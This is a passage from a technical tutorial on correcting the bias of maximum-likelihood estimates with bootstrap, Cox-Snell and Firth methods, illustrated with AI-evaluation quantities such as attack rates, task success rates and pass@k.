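In the gasoline data, the simulated bias was 68% of the precision used in the simulation. If that percentage is the same at other precision values, the linear correction gives 440.3/1.68, or about 262, almost the same as the Cox-Snell and Firth estimates. Under the same assumption, a double bootstrap would give about 345, so the second round would overshoot in the opposite direction from the first.

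When the bias function is curved, one can simulate the bias at the MLE, subtract it from the MLE, and repeat, each time simulating the bias at the latest corrected value and subtracting it from the original MLE. *A General Approach for Simulation-based Bias Correction in High Dimensional Settings* (2020) calls this the iterative bootstrap. The iterated bootstrap is a different method that takes more computation because it simulates from simulated datasets. With the iterative bootstrap, the estimated attack rate goes from 0.167 to 0.125, 0.135, 0.133 and so on. Successive rounds of the iterated bootstrap give the same values here, but only because the bias is proportional to the rate.

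Neither procedure is guaranteed to converge. With two attack times, the bias of the MLE equals the true rate, so the corrected value alternates forever between zero and the MLE. The linear formula still works and gives half the MLE.

### Correcting on the log scale

The corrected estimate, 2θ̂ − θ̄*, is negative whenever the simulated estimates average more than twice the MLE, even though a rate, a time or a cost cannot be negative. *Applications of Intentionally Biased Bootstrap Methods* (Hall and Presnell, 1998) gives the example of estimating the square of a mean whose true value is zero. The bootstrap correction subtracts roughly the squared standard error, so the result is negative whenever the sample mean is within one standard error of zero. In large samples this happens 68% of the time.

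One remedy is to bootstrap the logarithm of the parameter and exponentiate the corrected value, which guarantees a positive estimate. For the attack rate, the bias of log λ̂ is log n − ψ(n), where ψ is the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. At n = 5 this bias is 0.103 whatever the true rate is, so a single round removes all of it. The corrected rate is 0.167 × e^(−0.103) = 0.150 per hour.

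As with the analytic correction on the log scale, estimates of the rate itself are still 13% too high on average. The log-scale correction makes the geometric mean of repeated estimates equal the true rate, whereas the ordinary correction is meant to do this for the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean suits an evaluator who considers an estimate of twice the true rate as bad as an estimate of half the true rate. The arithmetic mean matters if the estimates will be added up, for example to predict the total number of successful attacks on several systems.

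*The Well-meaning Economist* (2019), a discussion paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, argues that ordinary unbiasedness is not always the right criterion. It calls a standard correction for models of logged data a counterproductive complication when the target is the geometric mean or a similar average.

### Why the more biased correction has less error

The next table compares the options for five attack times. It gives the bias and standard error as percentages of the true rate, and the MSE divided by the square of the true rate. The last row is the multiple of the MLE that minimizes the MSE.

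| Method | Rate per hour | Bias | Standard error | Relative MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE | 0.167 | +25% | 72% | 0.583 |
| Bootstrap on the log scale | 0.150 | +13% | 65% | 0.440 |
| Double bootstrap | 0.135 | +1.6% | 59% | 0.344 |
| Cox-Snell | 0.133 | 0% | 58% | 0.333 |
| Bootstrap | 0.125 | −6.3% | 54% | 0.297 |
| MLE × 0.6 | 0.100 | −25% | 43% | 0.250 |

Every method in the table multiplies the MLE by a fixed number, and a smaller multiplier also shrinks the random error. The bootstrap has 0.004 more squared bias than the Cox-Snell correction but 0.040 less variance. Its lower MSE is therefore a side effect of overcorrecting in a model where high estimates add the most to it. The double bootstrap undoes most of the overcorrection, so its MSE is higher.

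These differences fade quickly as the sample grows. At n = 20, the relative MSE is 0.0643 for the MLE, 0.0556 for the Cox-Snell correction and 0.0553 for the bootstrap. This fits with *Efficient bias correction for cross-section and panel data* (Hahn, Hughes and colleagues), which proves that for a broad class of estimators, the choice between bootstrap and analytic corrections does not affect the variance, even in an approximation more precise than the usual large-sample one.

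The slope of the bias function mainly determines whether a correction raises or lowers the variance. If the slope near the true value is c, the ordinary bootstrap correction multiplies the variance by about (1 − c)². The attack rate's bias function has a slope of +0.25, so the correction subtracts more from high estimates than from low ones, which lowers the variance. A negative slope raises it.

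For normally distributed data, the bias of the maximum-likelihood variance estimate has a negative slope as a function of the true variance. Suppose an evaluator assumes that the logarithms of five attack times are normal and estimates their variance by maximum likelihood. The estimate is 20% too low on average, and its relative MSE is 0.36. The bootstrap correction multiplies the estimate by 1.2, which reduces the bias to −4% but raises the relative MSE to 0.46. Removing the bias completely raises it to 0.50.

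Giles and Feng write that bootstrap correction generally increases the variance. But in many of the simulations in *On the Properties of Simulation-based Estimators in High Dimensions* (2018), the iterative bootstrap had a lower MSE than both standard and bias-reduced estimators. Kosmidis recommends checking the effect in a particular model with a small simulation, and advises against using the corrected estimates in tests and confidence intervals if the correction inflates the MSE. This means applying the whole correction to each simulated dataset and comparing the errors with those of the uncorrected MLE, preferably at several plausible parameter values.

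### How many simulations to run

The average θ̄* comes from a finite number of simulations, so two people who analyse the same data will get slightly different corrections. This Monte Carlo error has a standard error of s/√B, where s is the standard deviation of the simulated estimates. For the attack rate, s is 0.120:

| Simulated datasets, B | Monte Carlo standard error (per hour) | As a share of the estimated bias |
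|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0120 | 29% |
| 1,000 | 0.0038 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 0.0012 | 3% |

One can choose B by running a few hundred simulations to estimate s, deciding on an acceptable Monte Carlo standard error e, and setting B to (s/e)². An e of 0.0005 keeps the third decimal place fairly stable and requires about 58,000 simulations for the attack rate. These take little time when the estimate is a formula as simple as n/S, but may take hours when the model needs a slow numerical search.

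*The Bootstrap and Bagging*, part of the manual for the statistical programming language Stan, suggests about 100 datasets for estimating a standard error. That is often too few for a bias correction, since the bias is usually much smaller than the standard error. But using 100 datasets would raise the MSE of the corrected attack rate by only about 4%, because most of the error comes from having only five observations. The main reason to use more datasets is to make the result reproducible.

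Extra simulations matter more when an evaluator corrects many systems at once. If the software restarts from the same random seed for each system, the simulated exponential datasets are identical apart from their scale. Every corrected rate then has the same percentage error, which averaging over systems cannot reduce. With 100 datasets, this shared error is typically about 7% of the MLE, more than the bias remaining after correction. Using different seeds or a much larger B would solve the problem.

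A double bootstrap needs more simulations than a single bootstrap because it multiplies θ̄*, and therefore the Monte Carlo error in θ̄*, by three. With one second-level dataset for each first-level one, correcting the attack rate takes about five times as many first-level datasets to reach the same Monte Carlo error. Chang and Hall calculated that B must grow in proportion to n⁵ for this error to shrink as fast as the remaining bias. Going from 10 to 20 observations would multiply B by 32, so beyond very small samples, removing the remaining bias is rarely worth the extra simulations.

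### When a simulated dataset has no finite estimate

Suppose a system solves a task in 3 of 10 trials, so the estimated number of attempts per success is 3.33. As with cost per success, the bootstrap can't correct this estimate, because about 2.8% of the simulated datasets contain no successes and even one of them makes θ̄* infinite.

Replacing infinity with a large number doesn't help, because the choice of number determines the corrected estimate. If a dataset with no success counts as 100 attempts, the simulated average is 6.87 and the corrected estimate is −0.21 attempts.

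Discarding these datasets gives an average of 4.17 and a corrected estimate of 2.50. This is defensible if the evaluator would also have declined to give an estimate after ten real failures. But the correction then applies only to evaluations with at least one success, and the evaluator should report this limit and the share of simulated datasets discarded.

The problem can be hard to notice because software often stops its search at a large finite number. Kosmidis gives an example from a wine-tasting experiment in which the MLE was infinite but the program returned 28.90, with a standard error of 193,126. A few such values can dominate θ̄*, and their size depends on when the program stops searching. The most extreme simulated estimates are therefore worth inspecting before averaging. If a finite MLE exists but the search failed to find it, the search should be rerun from different starting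 values.

It is often better to change the estimator or the summary. Firth's method gave 5.20 in the wine example, with a standard error of 1.47. The median of the simulated estimates is another option, and it stays finite as long as fewer than half of them are infinite. For the attack rate, the simulated median is 0.178, and subtracting its excess over the MLE from the MLE gives 0.155 per hour. This corrects the estimator's median rather than its mean, so the rate is still too high on average.

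## How well do the corrections work on skewed, positive data?

The exponential model is simple enough to give exact answers for the attack rate. For models with a shape parameter, statisticians mostly rely on simulation. They choose true parameter values, generate thousands of datasets, apply each method to every dataset, and compare the estimates with the true values. Below, percentage bias is the average error divided by the absolute value of the true parameter, and percentage MSE is the MSE divided by the square of the true parameter, both multiplied by 100.

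### The gamma distribution

Giles and Feng generated 100,000 gamma datasets for each combination of four shapes (0.5, 1, 5 and 10) and six sample sizes from 10 to 250. Their bootstrap used 1,000 samples per dataset. With a true shape of 1, they report these results for the shape estimate:

| n | Bias, MLE | Bias, Cox-Snell | Bias, bootstrap | MSE, MLE | MSE, Cox-Snell | MSE, bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
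| 10 | +33.2 | +0.1 | −21.0 | 72 | 30 | 39 |
| 15 | +20.5 | 0.0 | −4.6 | 27 | 15 | 15 |
| 25 | +11.2 | 0.0 | −1.1 | 10.9 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| 50 | +5.2 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 4.1 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

The Cox-Snell correction removes almost all of the bias at every sample size. With ten observations, the uncorrected estimate is a third too high on average, and the bootstrap overcorrects it to a fifth too low. With 25 or more observations, the choice between the two corrections hardly matters.

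The bootstrap does worst on the rate (one over the scale) when the shape is 0.5 and n is 10. On average, the MLE is 63% too high and the bootstrap-corrected estimate is 48% too low. The bootstrap estimate's percentage MSE is 333, which is worse than 220 for the uncorrected estimate and 82 for Cox-Snell.

A few entries in the published table are clearly copying errors. For example, the bootstrap results for the scale at shape 5 and n = 25 match those for the rate to four decimal places. The figures quoted here fit the pattern of the neighbouring rows.

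### Why the bootstrap overcorrects the gamma shape

The MLE of the shape depends on the data only through D, the logarithm of the average minus the average of the logarithms. When the shape α is large, the estimate is close to 1/(2D), and 2nαD approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom (the distribution of a sum of n − 1 squared standard normal variables). One over such a variable averages 1/(n − 3), so

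E[α̂] ≈ αn/(n − 3)

When the shape α is large, the first-order bias is 3α/n, so the Cox-Snell correction multiplies the MLE by 1 − 3/n, or (n − 3)/n, which exactly cancels the factor above. The R package EnvStats uses nearly the same rule. Its manual page, *Estimate Parameters of Gamma Distribution*, gives the corrected shape as (1 − 3/n)α̂ + 2/(3n), following a 1975 suggestion by Anderson and Ray. The added term matters only when the shape is small.

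The bootstrap simulates from the fitted shape, so its simulated estimates average α̂n/(n − 3). The corrected estimate is then

2α̂ − α̂n/(n − 3) = α̂(n − 6)/(n − 3)

and its expectation is

α · n(n − 6)/(n − 3)² = α[1 − 9/(n − 3)²]

At n = 10, the formula gives a remaining bias of −18.4%, which matches what Giles and Feng found for a shape parameter of 10. This bias shrinks quickly as n grows because it is inversely proportional to the square of n − 3. At n = 25, the formula gives −1.9%, and Giles and Feng found −1.2%.

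The same approximation predicts the MSE, and here the gamma results look odd. A useful comparison is the Chaudhry-Ahmad distribution, a right-skewed distribution for positive data. The factor n/(n − 3) is exact for one of its parameters, because one over the square of a Chaudhry-Ahmad variable follows a well-studied distribution, the inverse Gaussian. Josmar Mazucheli and three colleagues simulated it in the Chilean Journal of Statistics (2020), with 10,000 datasets per setting and 1,000 bootstrap samples for each. At n = 10 the three sets of numbers are:

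| | Bias, MLE | Bias, Cox-Snell | Bias, bootstrap | MSE, MLE | MSE, Cox-Snell | MSE, bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | +42.9 | 0 | −18.4 | 100 | 40 | 30 |
| Chaudhry-Ahmad, true value 1 | +43.3 | +0.3 | −18.1 | 97 | 38 | 29 |
| Gamma, true shape 10 | +41.2 | −0.5 | −18.4 | 92 | 37 | 52 |

In theory the bootstrap should have the lower MSE, because multiplying the MLE by 4/7 shrinks the noise more than multiplying it by 7/10. It did in all 25 settings of the Chaudhry-Ahmad study, although the team concluded that the analytic correction was more efficient. The gamma study's bootstrap has far more random error than it should in theory. It also overcorrects more than expected at shape 1, leaving a bias of −21% when the reported biases of the MLE imply about −14%.

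Giles and Feng don't say whether they simulated from the fitted gamma distribution or resampled the data. Resampling only ten observations would add a lot of noise, and so would failures of the numerical search. Either way, their MSE figures for n = 10 are weak evidence against the parametric bootstrap, although it does overcorrect.

### Shape and scale need different treatment

Giles and Feng concluded that both corrections increase the variance and leave the MSE about the same. Their results support this for the scale but not for the shape. At shape 10 and n = 10, the Cox-Snell correction halves the variance of the shape estimate and raises the variance of the scale estimate by about a fifth.

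The correction multiplies the shape estimate by 0.7, which multiplies its variance by 0.49. The MLE of the scale is about 10% too low, so the correction multiplies it by about 1.1 and its variance by about 1.21. This raises the scale's percentage MSE from 19 to 22. An evaluator who needs the scale from one small dataset would do better to use the uncorrected estimate, unless they plan to average it over many systems.

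Correcting the shape and scale separately changes the implied mean, as the attack times showed, which is a problem if the evaluator wants a whole fitted distribution. EnvStats avoids this by dividing the sample mean by the corrected shape to get the scale. For the five attack times, this gives a shape of 0.59 and a scale of 10.2 hours, so the implied mean is still 6 hours. But with ten observations and a large shape, this scale estimate is about 29% too high on average, compared with 10% too low for the MLE.

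### The generalized Pareto distribution

The generalized Pareto distribution describes values above a high threshold, such as the longest few per cent of completion times. Its shape parameter, ξ, determines how heavy the tail is. A positive ξ gives a long right tail, zero gives the exponential distribution, and a negative ξ puts an upper limit on the values.

Giles, Feng and Godwin (2011), in *Bias-Corrected Maximum Likelihood Estimation of the Parameters of the Generalized Pareto Distribution*, simulated 50,000 datasets per setting, with sample sizes from 50 to 500. They used a parametric bootstrap with 1,000 samples. These are their results for ξ at n = 50:

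| True ξ | Bias, MLE | Bias, Cox-Snell | Bias, bootstrap | MSE, MLE | MSE, Cox-Snell | MSE, bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −11.8 | +1.0 | +0.8 | 30 | 22 | 28 |
| 0.2 | −26.3 | +3.4 | +1.7 | 99 | 71 | 86 |
| −0.2 | −35.7 | −30.4 | +3.1 | 76 | 81 | 53 |

For positive ξ, the bootstrap removes slightly more bias than the analytic correction, but the analytic correction has the lower MSE. The bias ranking is the reverse of the one for the gamma distribution. For ξ = −0.2, the bootstrap removes more bias and has the lower MSE.

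The bootstrap does well here because the bias of the MLE, in absolute terms, barely changes over a wide range of ξ, which is hard to see from the percentages. The bias is −0.047 when ξ is 0.4 and −0.071 when ξ is −0.2, so it makes little difference that the bootstrap evaluates it at the estimate instead of the true value.

The analytic formula is much less stable. Multiplying out the matrices for this distribution gives

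bias of ξ̂ ≈ −(1 + ξ)(3 + ξ)/[n(1 + 3ξ)]

which becomes infinite as ξ falls towards −1/3. At n = 50 it gives −0.048 for ξ = 0.2, close to the simulated −0.053. For ξ = −0.2 it gives −0.112, which is well over the simulated −0.071, and for ξ = −0.3 it gives −0.378. When the true ξ is positive, this steepness happens to help. The formula pushes low estimates up much more than high ones, which brings the estimates closer together and lowers the MSE.

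Because of the limit at −1/3, Giles and colleagues apply the formula only if the estimated ξ is at least −0.2, and otherwise keep the MLE. With a true ξ of −0.2 and 100 observations, only 37% of datasets met this condition, so much of the bias remained. They recommend this selective correction in most practical situations, partly because it takes less computation. That matters less now that refitting a two-parameter model a thousand times takes little computing time.

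*Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* (2020) also warns that analytic and bootstrap corrections can give quite different answers for extreme-value models. It adds that no correction formulas existed for the risk measures calculated from these models, such as a very high percentile. The bootstrap can still be applied directly to a percentile, as long as the estimate has a finite average.

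### Other distributions

For Weibull times, overcorrection is mild. The MLE of the shape divided by the true shape has the same distribution whatever the true shape is, so the bias is exactly proportional to the true shape. In Makalic and Schmidt's simulations, the bias was 17% of the true shape for ten observations. A parametric bootstrap with many simulations would therefore leave a bias of −(0.17)², or about −3%, compared with −18% for a large gamma shape. In *Asymptotic theory and first-order bias of the Wallace--Freeman estimator* (2026), the simulated bias of the Weibull shape followed the first-order formula almost exactly, which suggests that the analytic correction should work well too.

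The reciprocal of a Weibull variable has an inverse Weibull distribution. This distribution suits processes in which the hourly chance of success rises and then falls, as might happen if attackers learn quickly and later run out of ideas. Taking reciprocals leaves the shape estimate unchanged, so its first-order bias is the same as for Weibull times, about 14% with ten observations. Mazucheli, Menezes and Dey (2018), in *Bias-corrected maximum likelihood estimators of the parameters of the inverse Weibull distribution*, tested 24 combinations of shape and scale at sample sizes from 10 to 50. Both corrections reduced the bias and the root mean squared error. The paper swaps the labels on the bias formulas for the shape and the scale, so anyone copying the formulas needs to switch the labels back.

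Regression models let the parameters depend on other variables, such as a tester's experience. Medeiros, Araújo and Bourguignon (2020), in *Improved estimators in beta prime regression models*, studied a model for positive data with tails that can be much longer than those of the gamma distribution. The coefficients that describe the mean had almost no bias even with 30 observations, so they needed no correction. The coefficients that describe the precision did. For the precision intercept, whose true value was 1, the results with 30 observations and one explanatory variable were:

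| Method | Bias | MSE |
|---|---|---|
| MLE | 0.104 | 0.61 |
| Cox-Snell | 0.015 | 0.51 |
| Firth | 0.008 | 0.63 |
| Bootstrap | 0.006 | 1.08 |

The bootstrap's high MSE is mostly an artefact of Medeiros and colleagues generating only one bootstrap dataset for each of their 10,000 simulated datasets, which they did to save time. Averaging over all 10,000 still gives a good estimate of the remaining bias, but each corrected estimate contains the full random error of a single simulated estimate. Subtracting the variance of that error, about 0.60, from the MSE leaves roughly 0.48. With many bootstrap datasets for each simulated one, the bootstrap would therefore probably have performed about as well as Cox-Snell.

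Firth's method had a more serious problem when the model had three explanatory variables and the same 30 observations. Its MSE for this intercept was 1.61, compared with 0.60 for the MLE and 0.47 for Cox-Snell. The two corrections remove the same first-order bias, but they can behave very differently when a model has many parameters relative to the amount of data.

Results from other models are just as mixed. Ahmed and Algamal (2025) report in *Bias Reduction of Maximum Likelihood Estimation In Generalized Ramos-Louzada Distribution* that the corrections only roughly halved the bias in small samples. *Applying Bias-Correction Methods to Parameter Estimation for the Zeghdoudi Distribution* found that the parametric bootstrap outperformed Cox-Snell under various conditions. For data on proportions, *Improved estimators for a general class of beta regression models* (2008) found that with 20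 observations the parametric bootstrap had the lowest MSE for one parameter, while Cox-Snell had little bias for another when its true value was large. *Bootstrap Inference in Nonlinear Panel Data Models with Interactive Fixed Effects*, which concerns repeated observations of the same units, found the bootstrap preferable in relatively small datasets and the two methods similar in large ones.

### Why a ranking does not carry over

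Most of the differences between bootstrap results come from c, the slope of the bias function. Besides multiplying the variance by about (1 − c)², the ordinary bootstrap leaves about −c times the original bias if the bias is roughly a straight line near the true value. The studies above imply very different slopes:

| Parameter | n | Slope, c | Bias left by the bootstrap | Variance multiplied by |
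|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma shape (large shapes) | 10 | +0.43 | −18% | 0.33 |
| Weibull shape | 10 | +0.17 | −3% | 0.69 |
| Gamma scale (large shapes) | 10 | −0.10 | −1% | 1.21 |
| Generalized Pareto shape (ξ = 0.2) | 50 | +0.04 | +1% | 0.92 |

The last row agrees well with the simulations, in which the bootstrap left a bias of +1.7% and multiplied the variance by 0.93.

How well the Cox-Snell correction works depends on whether the error from leaving out the smaller terms of the bias cancels the error from using an estimate in place of the true parameter. These errors cancel exactly for the exponential rate and for large gamma shapes. They don't cancel for the generalized Pareto shape, and the formula is useless when that shape is close to −1/3. The errors may not cancel in a new model either, so a near-perfect result for the gamma distribution is little evidence that the correction will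 work for, say, a regression on task difficulty.

The ranking can also depend on the criterion and on how a study runs its bootstrap, as the beta prime results show. Simulating the MLE's bias at two plausible parameter values in the model being used is a more reliable guide. If the bias is almost the same at both, an ordinary bootstrap is likely to remove most of it. If the bias changes steeply but linearly, the linear correction described earlier is a better choice.

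### Samples smaller than ten

These simulation studies share some favourable conditions. They fit the same family of distributions that generated the data, so the model is always correct. All but the panel data study treat the observations as independent. The samples are also larger than in many AI evaluations. The smallest had 10 observations in the gamma, Chaudhry-Ahmad and inverse Weibull studies, 30 in the beta prime study and 50 in the generalized Pareto study, while METR's typical task has about four human timings.

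The gamma formulas predict problems with fewer than ten observations. The bootstrap correction multiplies a large estimated shape by (n − 6)/(n − 3), which is 0 at n = 6, −0.5 at n = 5 and −2 at n = 4. A gamma shape must be positive, so none of these factors gives a possible value. The five attack times have the same problem, even though their estimated shape is only 1.14. Shapes estimated from simulated datasets average about 2.2 times the fitted value, so the bootstrap correction gives roughly −0.25.

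The Cox-Snell correction gave a possible value, 0.57, but it isn't reliable either. With five or fewer observations, the estimated gamma shape has infinite variance, because occasionally all the times are nearly equal and the estimate becomes enormous. Multiplying the estimate by a constant doesn't make the variance finite. Bootstrapping the logarithm of the shape gives a shape of about 0.7. This method cannot produce a negative shape, and the logarithm has a finite variance.

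Adding parameters makes estimation harder. A Weibull model with an unknown minimum time has three parameters, and da Silva, Quintino and colleagues (2025) note in *Bias Reduction of Modified Maximum Likelihood Estimates for a Three-Parameter Weibull Distribution* that its likelihood may give no finite estimate. They add a penalty to a modified likelihood, which keeps the estimates finite and reduces their bias. With four or five recorded times, a model with fewer parameters is usually more sensible. One example is the exponential, whose corrected rate is exactly unbiased with two or more observations if the model holds.

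## Does a success rate from a few trials need correcting?

Many AI evaluations record only whether each trial succeeded or failed. If an evaluator fixes the number of trials in advance and the trials are independent, the observed success rate needs no bias correction. Quantities calculated from that rate often do need correction, and for some of them no unbiased estimator exists.

### The observed rate is already unbiased

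Suppose a system solves a task in s of n trials and its true success rate is p. The likelihood is proportional to pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ. The slope of its logarithm, s/p − (n − s)/(1 − p), is zero at p = s/n, so the MLE is the observed success rate. This estimate is unbiased because it is a plain average. It also has the smallest variance of any unbiased estimator, according to lecture notes for Simon Fraser University's mathematical statistics course, *STAT 801*.

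The estimate can still be very noisy. With a true rate of 30% and ten trials, its standard error is 14 percentage points. Another estimator may have a lower MSE, but it will be biased.

A simple rule determines which other quantities have an unbiased estimator. Let h(s) be any estimate based on the number of successes, and let C(n, s) be the number of ways to choose s trials out of n. The average of h(s) over repeated evaluations is

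Σₛ h(s) · C(n, s) pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ

The expected value of any estimator computed from n independent trials is a polynomial in the true success rate p, with no power higher than n. A quantity therefore has an unbiased estimator only if it is such a polynomial. The success rate has one, and so does pass@k when k is no larger than n. The expected number of attempts per success, 1/p, and the log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)], have no unbiased estimator because they are not polynomials in p.

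*Nonestimable parametric functions for some discrete distributions* (1987) proves that no quantity with an unlimited range has an unbiased estimator when the data can take only finitely many values. With ten trials, for example, an estimator of 1/p can take at most eleven values, one for each number of successes. Its average can't exceed the largest of these values, but 1/p grows without limit as p approaches zero.

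### Ten failures out of ten

If a system fails all ten trials, the MLE of its success rate is zero. The parametric bootstrap then simulates trials with a success rate of zero, so every simulated dataset contains ten failures. The estimated bias and standard error are therefore both zero, regardless of the number of datasets. Resampling the observed trials gives the same result.

When a system fails every trial, its estimated bias and standard error are both zero. The bias estimate happens to be correct, because the observed rate is unbiased whatever the true rate is, but the standard error estimate is badly wrong. A system with a true success rate of 10% fails every trial in 35% of ten-trial evaluations, yet the actual standard error of its observed rate is 9.5 percentage points. The same problem occurs when a system succeeds every time.

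### What Firth's method gains and costs

Evaluators often work with log-odds instead of probabilities, especially when they fit a logistic regression to estimate how success depends on task difficulty. The MLE of the log-odds, log[s/(n − s)], is infinite when the trials all fail or all succeed, but Firth's method still gives a finite estimate.

For the log-odds, the information is np(1 − p), so the Jeffreys prior is proportional to the square root of p(1 − p). Multiplying the likelihood by this prior adds half a success and half a failure to the data:

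pˢ⁺¹ᐟ²(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ⁺¹ᐟ²

This peaks at p = (s + ½)/(n + 1). For 0 successes in 10 trials, the estimate is 0.5/11, or 4.5%, and the log-odds are −3.04. J. B. S. Haldane and Francis Anscombe had already proposed the same adjustment in the 1950s.

A finite estimate makes comparisons possible. If one system solves a task in 4 of 10 trials and another solves it in none of 10, the MLE of the odds ratio between them is infinite, while Firth's method gives 14.5. That estimate is very uncertain with so little data, but it can still be used in a regression or an average.

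The cost appears when the result goes back to the probability scale. There the estimate has a bias of (½ − p)/(n + 1), so it is too high for rates below 50% and too low for rates above. Exact calculations for ten trials show both sides:

| True rate | Average Firth estimate of the rate | True log-odds | Average Firth estimate of the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 31.8% | −0.85 | −0.85 |
| 10% | 13.6% | −2.20 | −2.06 |
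| 5% | 9.1% | −2.94 | −2.50 |
| 1% | 5.5% | −4.60 | −2.93 |

With ten trials, Firth's estimate of the log-odds is almost unbiased when the true success rate is 30%. When the true rate is 1%, the estimate is far too high, because it cannot go below −3.04 and the true log-odds are −4.60. Firth's method removes only the first-order bias, and the remaining terms are large when the expected number of successes is well below one.

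Adding the half-success also reduces the variance on the probability scale. With ten trials, Firth's estimate has a lower MSE than the observed rate if the true rate is between about 9% and 91%. It has a higher MSE outside that range, where the true rates in most safety testing fall.

The bias does the most damage when estimates are averaged. Suppose an evaluator tries each of 100 harmful requests ten times and the true success rate is 1% for all of them. Applying Firth's method to each request separately and averaging the results gives about 5.5%. The average of the 100 observed rates is unbiased, and applying Firth's method once to all 1,000 trials gives a nearly unbiased estimate.

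The same thing happens in regressions. *Firth's logistic regression with rare events* (Puhr, Heinze and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with 5 events among 100 people in one group and 1 event among 5 people in another. Firth's method raises the estimated probabilities from 5% and 20% to 5.4% and 25%, which makes the average estimated probability across all 105 people 11.6% higher, in relative terms, than the observed proportion. *Progression to the mean* (2026), on clinical prediction models, describes the same pull of the Jeffreys prior towards 50%.

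Puhr and colleagues propose keeping Firth's coefficients but re-estimating the intercept by maximum likelihood, so that the average predicted probability equals the observed proportion. In their example, this gives 4.9% and 22.8%. For a single success rate, the model has only an intercept, so re-estimating it gives the observed rate, s/n. An evaluator can therefore report s/n as the success rate and reserve Firth's method for log-odds and regression coefficients.

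It is valuable for those purposes. *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (Kosmidis and Firth, 2018) proves that logistic regression estimates with this penalty are always finite as long as no explanatory variable is redundant. Its example ranks basketball teams by ability, using a model that also suits head-to-head comparisons of AI systems. The Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of their games, so the MLE of their ability was minus infinity. The software returned −19.24 with a standard error of 845, without warning. A naive test on those numbers finds no evidence that the 76ers were worse than a team that had won 13 of 17.

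### Estimating pass@k

The probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If a system solves a task once in ten attempts, substituting the observed rate of 0.1 for p gives a pass@5 estimate of 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41. This method tends to underestimate pass@5 because of the curvature described earlier.

The bootstrap simulates ten attempts at a success rate of 0.1 and calculates the plug-in estimate each time. These estimates average 0.349, which is 0.061 below 0.410, so the corrected estimate is 0.47. An exactly unbiased estimator also exists:

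1 − C(n − s, k)/C(n, k)

For one success in ten attempts, the formula gives 1 − C(9, 5)/C(10, 5) = 1 − 126/252 = 0.50. The fraction is the share of possible groups of five attempts that contain only failures.

The estimator is unbiased because any group of k attempts, chosen before they are run, has probability (1 − p)ᵏ of all failing. The fraction averages this outcome (1 if all k fail, 0 otherwise) over every possible group, so its expected value is also (1 − p)ᵏ. The groups overlap, but that affects only the variance.

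Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced this estimator to AI evaluation and proved the result algebraically. Because C(n − i, k)C(n, i)/C(n, k) equals C(n − k, i), the expected value of the fraction is

Σᵢ C(n − k, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = (1 − p)ᵏ Σᵢ C(n − k, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻ⁱ = (1 − p)ᵏ

The last sum equals 1 because it adds up all the probabilities of a binomial distribution with n − k trials.

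Chen and colleagues took the pass@k metric from a 2019 paper by Kulal and others, who made exactly k attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt worked. That method is also unbiased, but noisy. Chen and colleagues instead made 200 attempts at each of 164 programming problems and used the formula for k up to 100. The plug-in estimate is equivalent to drawing k attempts with replacement, so it can include the same failure twice. They found that its underestimate shrinks with more attempts but remains even when there are more than 5 × k. A system can therefore appear to improve just because the evaluator ran it more often.

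For a true success rate of 0.1 and ten attempts, the true pass@5 is 0.410, and exact calculations give:

| Method | Estimate from 1 success in 10 | Average estimate | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 0.41 | 0.349 | 0.292 |
| Bootstrap correction | 0.47 | 0.392 | 0.317 |
| Unbiased estimator | 0.50 | 0.410 | 0.327 |

The plug-in estimate has the lowest mean squared error (MSE) on a single task, but averaging over tasks reduces the variance but not the bias. If all the tasks had this success rate, the unbiased estimator would have the lower MSE with seven or more tasks, so it is the better choice for almost any benchmark. There is little reason to use the bootstrap here, because it leaves some bias and can give impossible estimates, such as a pass@5 of 1.004 from five successes in ten attempts.

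For large n, the binomial coefficients become too big for ordinary computer arithmetic. Chen and colleagues avoid this by multiplying s factors, 1 − k/i for each i from n − s + 1 to n, and subtracting the product from 1. The example has only one factor, 1 − 5/10.

A similar formula works for pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the usual unbiased estimator, C(s, k)/C(n, k) in the notation used here. With 3 successes in 5 trials and k = 2, the estimate is 0.3, compared with 0.36 from squaring the observed rate. Both formulas require repeated runs of a task to be independent and have the same success probability, a condition Zhao states.

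The unbiased pass@k estimator can be used once the number of attempts, n, reaches k, but when n = k it can only be 0 or 1. For a task with a success rate of 0.1, the standard error of the pass@5 estimate is 0.49 with five attempts, 0.33 with ten and 0.23 with twenty. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026), a study of diffusion language models, concludes that 2k to 4k attempts per problem are enough for a stable benchmark average.

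When k is larger than n, no unbiased estimator exists, because the expected value of any estimator based on n trials is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, and 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ has degree k. Extrapolation then needs an assumption about how success rates vary between tasks. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that fits a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1, to the tasks' success rates. The method groups the observed rates into intervals so that it can include tasks with no successes. The prediction is the average of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ over the fitted distribution.

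This uses the easier tasks to estimate success rates on the harder ones, so the result depends on the assumed shape of the distribution near zero. Tasks with success rates of 1% and 0.1% will usually both show 0 successes in 10 attempts. With 100 attempts, their chances of at least one success are 63% and 10%.

### What zero successes can establish

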